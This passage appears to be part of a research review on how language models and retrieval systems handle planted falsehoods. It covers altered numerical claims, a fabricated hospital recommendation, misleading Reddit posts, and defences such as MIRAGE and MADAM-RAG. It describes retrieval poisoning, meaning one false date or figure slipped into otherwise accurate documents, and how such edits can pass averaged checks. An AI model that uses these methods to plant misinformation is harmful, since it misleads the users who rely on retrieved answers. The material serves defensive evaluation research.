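Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93.1% of the wrong ranges but also 56.1% of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini caught the fewest errors of the five models and raised the fewest false alarms. For numbers in words, GPT-5 rejected 86.4% of the wrong versions and 23.0% of the correct ones, a gap of 63 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 50 points. GPT-5 was better at distinguishing wrong versions from correct ones, but less so than its detection rate alone suggests.

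With reasoning turned on, the prompt with six altered examples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate from 82.6% to 86.9% for wrong numbers in words and from 58.8% to 88.2% for negative numbers. It also lowered the model's acceptance of unaltered true claims from 71.5% to 63.1%.

Qwen3-32B generated more reasoning when it was wrong, averaging about 876 tokens, than when it was right, averaging 397. In one case it generated nearly 7,000 tokens and repeated the figure given in the evidence 198 times. The extra length may be a result of difficult claims rather than the cause of the errors.

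### Training small models on altered claims

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, later reported that training could remove much of this weakness. They applied the same six types of change to QuanTemp and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their main method, QLoRA, keeps a compressed model fixed and trains small matrices added to its layers. Half of the training examples had altered numbers.

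When a change made a true claim false, all four sizes had a higher average accuracy than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not have this training. The averages include masked and negative numbers, which the table shows separately. The "changed figures" column combines the other four types, weighted by how many test claims each had. The last column shows how often models accepted true claims with correctly restated numbers.

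| Model | Changed figures | Negative | Masked | All six types | Accepted correct restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 90% | 39.2% | 17.0% | 74.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 53.9% | 19.6% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 81% | 27.3% | 8.9% | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 84% | 100% | 99.5% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 85% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 88.2% | 90.1% |
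| Qwen3-4B, trained | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 97% | 98.1% | 100% | 97.7% | 91.4% |

The two smallest models lead because of their results on masked and negative numbers. On changed figures, they caught fewer errors than GPT-5.4 Pro but also rejected fewer correct restatements. The 4B and 8B models did better than GPT-5.4 Pro on both measures. The main results are for compressed models, and the highest average among them was 98.7%, from an 8B model trained only on altered examples.

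Ordinary training, which used only unaltered claims, made the weakness much worse. The trained 8B model accepted 95.8% of unaltered true claims but rejected only 8.7% of the altered ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the wording of true claims without comparing their numbers with the evidence.

#### Limits of the training

The training worked best on changes that resembled the training examples. Without examples of numbers written in words, the 8B model caught only 62.0% of changes of that type. Without masked examples, it caught 13.4% of masked claims. Leaving out random replacements or approximations did little harm, so the model had learned something general about wrong figures, though it could still miss them in an unfamiliar format.

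A further experiment used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit. Here the edit changes a number in the evidence, not in the claim. The trained 8B model judged 78.4% of these cases correctly, compared with 91.0% for the untrained version. The trained model accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". Its training had taught it to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which is the wrong test when a claim sets a minimum.

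Training on VitaminC instead raised accuracy on that dataset to 98.1%, but the resulting model scored only 80.9% on QuanTemp. A model trained on both datasets scored about 98% on each. A developer would therefore need training examples of both kinds. Aarnes and Setty tested only Qwen3 models, with one run for each result, and they warn that the gains may not extend to unit conversions, date arithmetic or numbers in tables.

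The researchers found that both models were less accurate when the error was small. The untrained 8B model was right 88.0% of the time when the altered figure was within 10% of the original, and 96.7% of the time when it was off by more than 100%. For the trained model, the rates were 95.5% and 99.6%. These groups include claims that were already false, which models judge well anyway, so the results probably understate how difficult small errors are to detect.

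Relative size is also a poor measure for dates. Moving Turing's death from 1954 to 1956 changes the year by only 0.1%, and moving it by a century changes the year by about 5%, so both errors would fall into the group within 10%.

### When the evidence contains the wrong number

Both studies gave the model a claim and enough evidence to judge it, so the model only had to compare the two. When a RAG system retrieves an altered page, that page is the evidence, so even an accurate verifier would accept its wrong figure, as a citation check does.

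The same problem affects stricter forms of matching. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a protocol that marks a number in an answer as verified only if a program can match it to a structured record of the value, its unit, the date and what it refers to. This catches figures that the model changes while writing the answer, but if someone has altered the record, the program will mark the altered figure as verified.

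Without an independent source, the model can check the number only against what it learned in training, as in *ClashEval*'s tests of altered doses and records. This is harder because the model must have learned the exact value. If it has learned only that Turing died in the 1950s, it has no basis for rejecting the false date 1956.

*Tools Fail* (2024) tested a related skill by giving models wrong answers from a calculator. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Command-R+ detected most of the errors, including some on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves. Smaller models accepted too many of the calculator's wrong answers. All the models rejected far fewer errors when the answers were above one million. Models can recalculate a sum, at least roughly, but not a date of death or a drug's maximum dose.

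### How models represent the size of numbers

Language models may miss small numerical errors when checking from memory partly because their internal representations of a number's size are imprecise. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained simple linear models to estimate a number's size from the internal activity of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% on artificial text and 19% on scientific papers. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their estimated sizes was no better than guessing which was larger.

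Yuchi and colleagues found that the models could still compare the written numbers directly, and made no mistakes when both used the same notation. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 70% when only one number was in scientific notation, though GPT-4.1 reached 94%. This fits the good results on altered claims, where the evidence usually contains the correct figure in a similar form.

Several studies find that the distance between a model's internal representations of two numbers depends on the numbers' ratio. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that a logarithmic scale fitted the number representations in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B better than a linear one in every layer tested. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found that consecutive numbers lie closer together as they get larger, although only one of its two methods showed this.

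On a logarithmic scale, the distance between a true value *x* and an altered value *x′* is

$$D = |\ln x' - \ln x|$$

Changing Turing's year of death from 1954 to 1956 gives a distance of about 0.001. Changing his age from 41 to 43 gives about 0.048. On this scale, the same two-year error is almost 50 times larger in the age than in the year.

A model's logarithmic representation of quantities doesn't reliably predict how well it can compare them. Cacioli asked models to compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B needed a difference of about 20% to tell them apart, while Mistral-7B showed no comparable threshold. Both models also represented durations and lengths logarithmically, but did no better than chance when comparing them.

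Models also represent numbers by their digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that wrong answers to simple sums often had digits similar to the correct answer's, even when the values were far apart. The models in *Tools Fail* rejected wrong answers more often when more of the written symbols had changed, but the size of the numerical difference mattered much less.

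If models remember dates mainly as digits, their sensitivity to an error may not depend on how many years off the date is. Changing 1954 to either 1956 or 1964 alters one digit, although the second error is five times as large. The experiments on size and digits used isolated numbers, comparisons and arithmetic, so they don't establish how precisely a model remembers a particular date.

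## True passages that carry one false claim

A page that gives the wrong year for someone's death may otherwise be accurate. A check that gives the whole page one score can pass it even if it detects the error, because the accurate claims outweigh the false one. Checking each claim separately avoids this, but it raises more false alarms and requires evidence for every claim.

### How an average hides one error

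Suppose a passage makes 20 factual claims and a checker finds support for 19 of them. The average score is 0.95, so the passage passes a threshold of 0.9. A passage of *n* claims with one error scores

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

At this threshold, one error is enough to reject a passage of nine claims but not a passage of ten. A passage of 50 claims could contain five errors and still pass.

Perplexity is also an average over all the words in a text. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a test of single statements, which measured whether a language model was more likely to generate true statements from factual texts or similar false ones. The two measures sometimes ranked models differently, and when they did, the statement test agreed better with human judgements of the models' factual accuracy. The paper did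 not test whether models can find an error in a passage.

A stricter rule rejects a passage if the checker flags any claim in it. Even a fairly accurate checker then rejects many true passages. If it wrongly flags each true claim 2% of the time, it rejects a wholly true passage of *n* claims with probability

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

This is 33% for 20 claims and 64% for 50. To reject only 5% of true passages with 20 claims, the checker could flag no more than about one true claim in 390.

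The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, meaning that one false alarm doesn't change the chance of another. In practice they probably cluster, since odd wording or poor evidence can affect several claims in the same passage. The checker would reject 2% of true passages if its false alarms always affected all 20 claims at once, and 40% if it never flagged more than one claim per passage.

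The next table compares the two rules for passages of 20 claims. It is based on the same 2% false-alarm rate and independence assumption, plus an assumed 70% chance that the checker catches a false claim.

| Rule | Wholly true passages rejected | Passages with one false claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if the average is below 0.9 | 0.7% | 4% |
| Reject if the checker flags any claim | 33% | 80% |

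A third option is to remove the flagged claims and keep the rest of the passage. The checker still removes 70% of the false claims but now only 2% of the true ones, an average of 0.4 per wholly true passage. This is the main argument for working with claims instead of passages.

### Four steps in checking claims

A claim-level check has four steps, and a small error can survive any of them.

1. **Split the passage into claims.** A sentence may contain several. "The museum opened in 1876 and holds 4,000 paintings" makes two claims, and if the checker judges them together, the true one can hide the false one. Very small claims create a different problem, because "it closed two years later" means little without the sentence before it.
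2. **Find evidence for each claim.** The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the passage, or the false claim will simply support itself.
3. **Judge the claim.** The usual labels are supported, contradicted and insufficient evidence.
4. **Decide what to keep.** The hard cases are claims with insufficient evidence. Keeping them lets in a false figure that appears on only one page. Dropping them removes true facts that appear on only one page, which are often the reason for using retrieval.

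### How MIRAGE checks claims

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind for long answers. The defence retrieves 20 passages per question, splits them into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim. In a sample of 30 questions, there were about 50 sentences per question, or two to three per passage.

MIRAGE then looks for agreement and disagreement between sentences from different passages. To save time, it compares two sentences *a* and *b* only if they share enough words:

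$$\mathrm{overlap}(a, b) = \frac{|T(a) \cap T(b)|}{\min(|T(a)|, |T(b)|)}$$

MIRAGE compares two sentences only if the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number in the shorter sentence, is at least 0.62. The false sentence "The museum opened to the public in 1876" shares four of the five words in "The museum opened in 1874", an overlap of 0.8, so MIRAGE compares the two. It also shares four words with "Visitors were first admitted to the museum in 1874", but here the false sentence is the shorter one, with seven distinct words, so the overlap is 0.57 and MIRAGE never compares them. In the sample, this filter removed about 96% of the possible pairs when half of the passages were altered. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss paraphrased contradictions.

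An NLI model scores the remaining pairs. The weight for support is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of entailment, or zero if that is negative. The weight for contradiction is the probability of contradiction. The larger weight decides the label, which tilts the result towards contradiction. For example, a pair with a 60% chance of entailment and a 30% chance of contradiction has a support weight of 0.2 and a contradiction weight of 0.3, so it counts as a contradiction.

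MIRAGE also searches for passages that dispute up to eight of the top-ranked claims. It then gives each claim *c* a score:

$$s(c) = \ln(1 + m) + 0.5\,t + 0.3\,r$$

Here *m* is the number of claims that support it, *t* is a fixed trust value for the type of website, and *r* is the retrieval score. Finally, it looks for the set of claims with the highest total after adding the weights for support within the set and subtracting those for contradiction.

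#### An example with two sources

Eletter and colleagues illustrate MIRAGE's scoring with six passages about Alan Turing. Sentences from Britannica and Wikipedia date his death to 7 June 1954, so they support each other and score 1.22 and 1.40. A sentence from an invented, low-trust website claims that Turing lived until 1962 and won a Nobel Prize. It scores 0.32, and MIRAGE drops it.

The result can be different if someone alters the Wikipedia sentence to give 1956 and no other passage mentions Turing's death. Neither sentence then has any support. With the same trust and retrieval values, the Britannica sentence scores 0.53 and the altered one scores 0.71, because MIRAGE gives Wikipedia a trust value of 0.90 and Britannica, as an ordinary commercial site, 0.50. If the contradiction between them has a weight of 0.9, the possible totals are:

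| Sentences kept | Total |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.33 |
| Britannica only (1954) | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia only (1956) | 0.71 |

The rule therefore favours the altered sentence, unless the search for disputing passages finds one. A third source with the correct date would reverse the result, since the two true sentences would support each other. This calculation applies the published formula to an invented case and isn't a test of the system.

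#### When MIRAGE ignores the documents

MIRAGE uses the documents only if the remaining claims come from at least two websites and no more than 98% of the links between those claims are contradictions. The second limit is very loose, since 49 contradictions and one supporting link would pass. If both conditions are met, the model answers from the remaining claims and cites them. Otherwise it answers from memory.

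### What the MIRAGE results show

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini alter passages from web searches while keeping them fluent and on topic. Each alteration was a single changed fact, a direct contradiction, misleading framing or an invented detail. One altered passage placed the International Criminal Court in Geneva instead of The Hague. Another dated both the signing of the United Nations Charter and its entry into force to 1950 instead of 1945, so the interval between them remained correct.

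The researchers scored answers with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each against separate web searches. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many claims have support and whether the answer contains enough of them. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | No retrieval | Unaltered: RAG | Unaltered: MIRAGE | Half altered: RAG | Half altered: MIRAGE | All altered: RAG | All altered: MIRAGE |
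|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 | 25.1 | 70.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 45.1 | 74.9 | 32.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 46.6 | 75.0 | 30.9 | 71.4 |

Ordinary RAG did much worse than no retrieval when half the passages were altered. MIRAGE recovered most of the loss without lowering scores for unaltered passages.

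When all the passages were altered, MIRAGE did well because it blocked retrieval for every question, so its scores were close to those with no retrieval. Eletter and colleagues attribute the remaining difference partly to MIRAGE's fallback prompt, which instructs the model to express uncertainty and avoid speculation.

It isn't clear how much of this blocking came from detecting falsehoods. MIRAGE labels a passage's website as unknown if it can't find a web address, and the paper doesn't specify whether the altered passages kept the addresses of the originals. If they didn't, a fully altered set would count as one unknown website and fail the two-website rule whatever it contained. Removing that rule lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction rule lowered it only to 74.2. Missing addresses wouldn't explain why MIRAGE also blocked 51.4% of questions when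 half of the passages were altered, since the unaltered half would usually come from several websites.

Answering from memory lowered scores most on questions about people's lives, where GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0 without retrieval and 84.5 with unaltered passages. With MIRAGE, it scored 70.1 when half of the passages were altered and 61.9 when all were.

We can also learn little from the results about a single planted error. The researchers altered at least half of the passages, but single changed facts made up only about a quarter of the total. They also didn't report results for each type of alteration, and the types overlap. An example of misleading framing, about the hacker Kevin Mitnick, changes his year of death and the length of his prison sentence.

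VeriScore's result is an average over the claims in an answer, so an answer with 19 supported claims and one planted falsehood can still score about 95. A high score therefore doesn't show that MIRAGE kept the false claim out. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini with MIRAGE even scored slightly higher when half of the passages were altered (91.6) than when none were (90.8).

A manual check of 150 pairs of claims gives a more direct measure. The NLI model agreed with the human labels on 90.7% of the pairs but identified only 71.4% of those that people had labelled unsupported. MIRAGE works best when false passages disagree with one another, and the researchers warn that a falsehood repeated across several sources may appear trustworthy.

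### Misleading documents with few false sentences

Some misleading documents contain no false claim for claim-level checking to find. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a dataset built from real Reddit posts (unrelated to the defence of the same name). These posts mislead through tone, omission or selective emphasis, and rarely contain explicit falsehoods.

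The dataset has 2,648 claims made by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024 and rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The researchers reduced PolitiFact's six-point scale to true and false and left out the intermediate ratings. They collected 16,331 posts on the same subjects and showed each one to GPT-4 with the related claim. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4 then judged the claim correctly, misleading if it judged the claim wrongly, and unrelated if the post didn't help either way. This gave 2,685 supporting, 1,812 misleading and 11,834 unrelated posts.

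"Misleading" here therefore means that a post misled GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed on which posts were supporting and which misleading, with Cohen's kappas of 0.79 and 0.65.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier with and without the posts. The prompts with posts included a warning that the context might be irrelevant or wrong. About half of the claims were true, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the accuracies of six of the models.

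| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Posts linked to the claim | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 52.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 50.1% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 51.9% | 33.4% |
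| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 61.1% | 36.8% |

All eight models were most accurate without any posts. Ordinary retrieval often lowered accuracy only slightly, by about half a point for o4-mini with five posts, but DeepSeek R1 lost 12 points. Retrieving more posts also turned up misleading ones more often, for 21.3% of claims with one post and 44.8% with five.

The last column shows the largest drops, but they are also the least surprising, because the researchers chose those posts for having misled a similar model. According to the paper, accuracy fell by an average of 46.5% relative to the results without posts. That figure matches the table only if the average excludes the smallest model, OLMo-1B. The average for all eight models is about 43.5%.

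#### Posts that are partly true

Zeng and colleagues divide the misleading posts into three groups: overtly misleading, partially true and challenging. They give examples but no counts or accuracy for each group, so the dataset doesn't show whether partially true posts mislead models more often than the others.

The claim in the partially true example is that the economy added 500,000 jobs. The post complains about unemployment but also mentions that official reports show job gains. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B judged the claim correctly, while some other models apparently based their answers on the post's general tone. The claim in the challenging example is about job growth in the 2000s, but the post gives accurate figures for 2024.

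A claim-level check would probably accept both posts. The 2024 figures are correct, and a complaint about unemployment is an opinion. The mistake is using them to judge a claim about something else. To catch it, a checker would have to test whether each sentence is true and also whether the evidence covers the same period and quantity as the question.

The posts are therefore almost the reverse of a page with one false sentence planted among true ones. The post about unemployment, for example, has a relevant true sentence among discouraging opinions. Good performance on RAGuard wouldn't show that a system could find a changed date.

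People seemed to handle the posts better than the models did. Zeng and colleagues gave 64 claims to two experts in related fields and two people with little political knowledge. When they saw the posts, the non-experts became more accurate and the experts stayed about as accurate as before, while the models became less accurate. With only four people, this is weak evidence about human readers. The sample also contained 36 supporting posts and 20 misleading ones, so the posts could help a careful reader more often than mislead one.

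### One false recommendation in a hospital note

A medical study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, came closer to testing one false claim in a genuine text. Two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. The researchers then asked language models to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information.

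The models accepted the false recommendation in nearly half of these tests, even though the prompt included an instruction to look for errors. The false recommendations in the notes included drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. More than half of the models accepted at least some recommendations like these.

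The researchers also tested health myths from social media and short clinical scenarios written for the study. Models accepted these much less often, so the average acceptance rate across all three kinds of text was nearly a third. In *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, senior researcher Eyal Klang concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

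The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the notes and the social media posts differed in their claims as well as their writing style. A model's training data may include many published corrections of a popular myth, but it has none for a newly invented recommendation. A clearer test would put the same false claim into both a discharge note and a social media post.

The researchers varied the wording around the same claims, which gives better evidence that presentation matters. When the prompt appealed to authority, models accepted false claims more often overall. When it appealed to popularity, acceptance fell from nearly a third to about an eighth. Most of the other misleading arguments also lowered acceptance or made little difference, perhaps because an obviously weak argument made the models more likely to reject the claim it supported.

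Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted them more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. But a mid-sized model had one of the lowest rates. Another model appeared to do very well only because it refused to answer in the required format.

Accounts differ on how many models the study included. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and the HealthManagement.org summary give 20, while Mount Sinai gives nine. The University of Nebraska Medical Center adds that the 20 included models trained specifically for medical use.

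Each model judged the text without retrieving other documents, so it had to recognise the false recommendation from its own medical knowledge. A hospital system could also compare each recommendation with treatment guidelines or the patient's earlier records. However, someone making an ordinary request for a summary of a note wouldn't ask the model to look for errors, so in routine use a model might repeat such a recommendation more often than you would expect from these results.

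## How conflict-resolving systems perform against plausible false documents

In the hospital study, models judged one text at a time. A RAG system usually has several documents on the same question, and a conflict-resolving system tries to identify which are correct. Astute RAG, described earlier, compares the documents with a passage the model writes from memory. MADAM-RAG has copies of a model debate the documents. Both can beat plain prompting, but the benefit depends on the number of false documents and, even more, on the model.

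### The RAMDocs dataset

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* introduces MADAM-RAG and RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions, each with one to three correct answers. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. A document about the basketball player gives 1963 and a document about a scientist of the same name gives 1956, so a complete answer includes both years. A check that kept only one of them would discard a true answer.

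The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in real retrieved pages with a plausible wrong one. Each question comes with up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. Questions have 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a correct answer and 0.61 support a wrong one.

In the Jordan example, the false document gives 1998 as the basketball player's year of birth. Another document records that he won a college championship in 1982 and joined the Chicago Bulls in 1984, which rules out 1998 but wouldn't rule out a false year such as 1964. RAMDocs doesn't grade its replacements by how far they are from the correct answer, so its scores combine easy cases like this one with harder ones.

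### How MADAM-RAG reaches an answer

MADAM-RAG assigns one agent to each document. The agents are separate calls to the same language model.

1. Each agent reads only its own document and answers the question, with an explanation.
2. An aggregator reads all the answers and writes a combined answer, also with an explanation.
3. Each agent rereads its document alongside the combined answer, then keeps or changes its own answer.
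4. The second and third steps repeat until no agent changes its answer, or for at most three rounds. The aggregator then gives the final answer.

Because the agents first read separately, an answer that appears in only one document is considered even if four documents support another. But the debate adds no evidence. Suppose one document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1964, and no other document mentions his age. The agents can only repeat their documents and draw on the model's memory, which they all share. The debate would then amount to a prior-agreement check in several steps, with the same weakness when the model doesn't know the exact year. The researchers didn't test this case.

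The study compared four methods on three datasets, RAMDocs, FaithEval and AmbigDocs, using three models from 2024. In the part of FaithEval used, documents conflict but only one answer is correct. In AmbigDocs, several answers are correct and there are no planted falsehoods. A response counted as correct only if it included every correct answer and none that appeared only in false documents.

| Dataset and model | Memory only | Plain prompting | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
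|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
| FaithEval, Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 44.6% | 57.7% |
| FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 38.5% |
| AmbigDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| AmbigDocs, Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 41.2% | 39.8% | 52.7% |
| AmbigDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 1.0% | 51.5% | 15.0% | 63.0% |
| RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
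| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| RAMDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every row, though on RAMDocs with Llama it led plain prompting by only 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500. A method designed to resolve conflicts can resolve conflicts that it should leave open. Astute RAG beat plain prompting on FaithEval but did worse than plain prompting on AmbigDocs, and much worse with GPT-4o-mini.

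A system fails a RAMDocs question if it accepts a falsehood or leaves out one of the correct answers, and many of the questions have no false document at all. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models usually accepted the falsehoods.

### The number of false documents and their plausibility

A further experiment, run only on Llama 3.3 70B, used 200 questions that each had two correct answers, with one document supporting each answer, and added one, two or three documents that promoted the same wrong answer. As the false documents increased from one to three, the scores of plain prompting and Astute RAG each fell by 46%, though the paper doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest.

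Some of that fall could come from models dropping a correct answer when another answer has more support. A separate experiment suggests that this effect is small. It used 200 questions with no false documents and raised the number of documents supporting one correct answer from one to three, while the other correct answer kept one. Scores with plain prompting then fell by at most 8%, so most of the fall in the first experiment probably came from models including the wrong answer.

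Neither experiment varied how plausible the false documents were. The researchers made them all in the same way, so the 46% reflects the effect of repeating a falsehood in more documents while its plausibility stays roughly constant.

The two effects could easily substitute for each other. To extend the earlier calculation with odds, suppose that *k* documents support a false answer and that each multiplies the odds in its favour by *w*:

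$$O_{\text{after}} = O_{\text{before}} \times w^k$$

Suppose *w* is 5, so each document multiplies the odds by 5. If a believable wrong year starts at odds of 1 to 4, one document raises them to 1.25 to 1. An absurd year that starts at 1 to 100 needs three documents to reach the same odds. These numbers are invented, and the formula wrongly treats documents by the same attacker as independent evidence. But the example shows why results from tests with several documents may not apply to a near-prior falsehood, which might need only one.

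To separate the effect of a falsehood's plausibility from the effect of the number of documents that contain it, researchers would have to vary both on the same questions. For example, they could plant dates that are wrong by 2, 20 or 200 years, and test each date in one, two and three documents. Sun and colleagues varied plausibility and the RAMDocs experiment varied the number of documents, but they used different models, questions and scoring, so their results can't be combined to separate the two effects.

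### Abandoned answers and misplaced confidence

Yigit-Sert's 2026 evaluation also varied the number of false passages, but it measured how often they made a model give up an answer it already had right. Let *W* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without documents. The override rate in a condition *c* is the share of these that it then gets wrong:

$$\text{override}_c = \frac{|\{i \in W : \text{wrong in condition } c\}|}{|W|}$$

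Each question came with three passages, and the number of false ones rose from none to three. The false passages were written in a confident, encyclopedic style and were meant to differ subtly from the truth. The model was prompted to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, but the system had no separate stage for resolving conflicts. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

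| False passages | GPT-4o, wrong out of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 (37.8%) | 20 (41.7%) |
| One | 31 (41.9%) | 23 (47.9%) |
| Two | 34 (45.9%) | 28 (58.3%) |
| Three | 42 (56.8%) | 27 (56.3%) |

(The paper reports that Llama answered 49 questions correctly without documents, but its rates fit 48.)

With one false passage among three, each model lost only three more answers than it did when all three were supposedly correct. GPT-4o's largest drop came when the last correct passage was removed. This fits the idea that even one true document gives a model something to compare a falsehood with, although a difference of a few questions is weak evidence. Each false passage also replaced a true one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding false text from that of removing true text.

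The override rate counts a hedged non-answer and a confident falsehood as the same failure. Yigit-Sert's second measure distinguishes them. She rated each answer's wording as uncertain (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). Wrong answers after three false passages had a higher average rating than wrong answers after clean passages, by 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama. With one false passage, the increases were 1.165 for GPT-4o and 0.873 for Llama.

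Those differences are very large for a scale with a maximum of 2. GPT-4o's average rose by 1.607, so its 28 wrong answers after clean passages averaged at most 0.393, which means at least 17 were rated uncertain and at most 5 assertive. Its 42 wrong answers after false passages averaged at least 1.607, so at least 26 were assertive. The number of assertive wrong answers therefore rose at least fivefold, while the override rate rose by 19 points.

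Yigit-Sert made the ratings behind this calculation by hand and reported no check by a second person. If the ratings are roughly right, the high override rate with clean passages comes mostly from models becoming unsure, while false passages made them confidently wrong. A user is more likely to notice the first kind of failure.

Only the override and confidence measures are limited to questions that the model could answer unaided. Yigit-Sert also measured accuracy on all 100 questions, and it differed significantly between the four conditions for both models. The questions came from TruthfulQA, so some of the false passages may have supported myths that were common in the model's training data.

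The question about neurons in the brain comes closest to testing a falsehood near the model's prior belief, since the false figure of 97 billion is only about 13% too high. The model adopted this figure when two of the three passages were false, even though the third was meant to be correct. Other examples were much cruder, including one where the model concluded from false passages that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight.

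### Rebuttals that match the evidence

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on conflicts between pieces of evidence. Their dataset has 5,781 items, of which 1,004 concern misinformation. Some of these pair findings from scientific abstracts with plausible false rebuttals that match them in number, tone and complexity. The rest come from ConflictBank, the 2024 benchmark mentioned earlier.

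On the misinformation items, GPT-5 answered 61.5% correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 27.5%. Even the three commercial models, which were among the strongest of 2025, did poorly. When true and false statements are equally numerous and equally well written, and nothing identifies a trustworthy source, the documents give a reader little basis for choosing between them. The reader must then rely on prior knowledge, which is difficult when the question concerns the findings of a particular scientific paper. The low scores may therefore reflect the limits of the evidence as much as the models' ability to weigh it.

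Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest accuracy of the three large commercial models but the highest faithfulness score (89.9%, compared with 83.2% for GPT-5). Faithfulness is the share of claims in a reply that the supplied evidence supports, so a claim taken from a false rebuttal counts as fully supported, as it would in a citation check.

Yang and colleagues argue that models often register a conflict internally without resolving it. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish conflicting evidence from consistent evidence. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. However, they made the consistent version of each misinformation item by deleting the false evidence, so a classifier could have picked up on the shorter length or the smaller number of statements. Versions of equal length would give a clearer result.

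Models also gave too much weight to whichever evidence came first, whereas Llama2-7B favoured the last passage in Xie et al.'s experiment. Yang and colleagues reduced this bias by shifting the model's internal activity towards the average of the activity each piece of evidence produced alone. With this correction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on misinformation rose from 27.5% to 35.4%. The method helps a model consider all the evidence, but it can't identify which part is false.

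These experiments didn't vary the size of the error, and a rebuttal that reverses a scientific finding isn't a small numerical change. They show that plausible contradictions still mislead capable models, but they don't show how much a false claim's closeness to the truth contributes.

### Detectors and false updates

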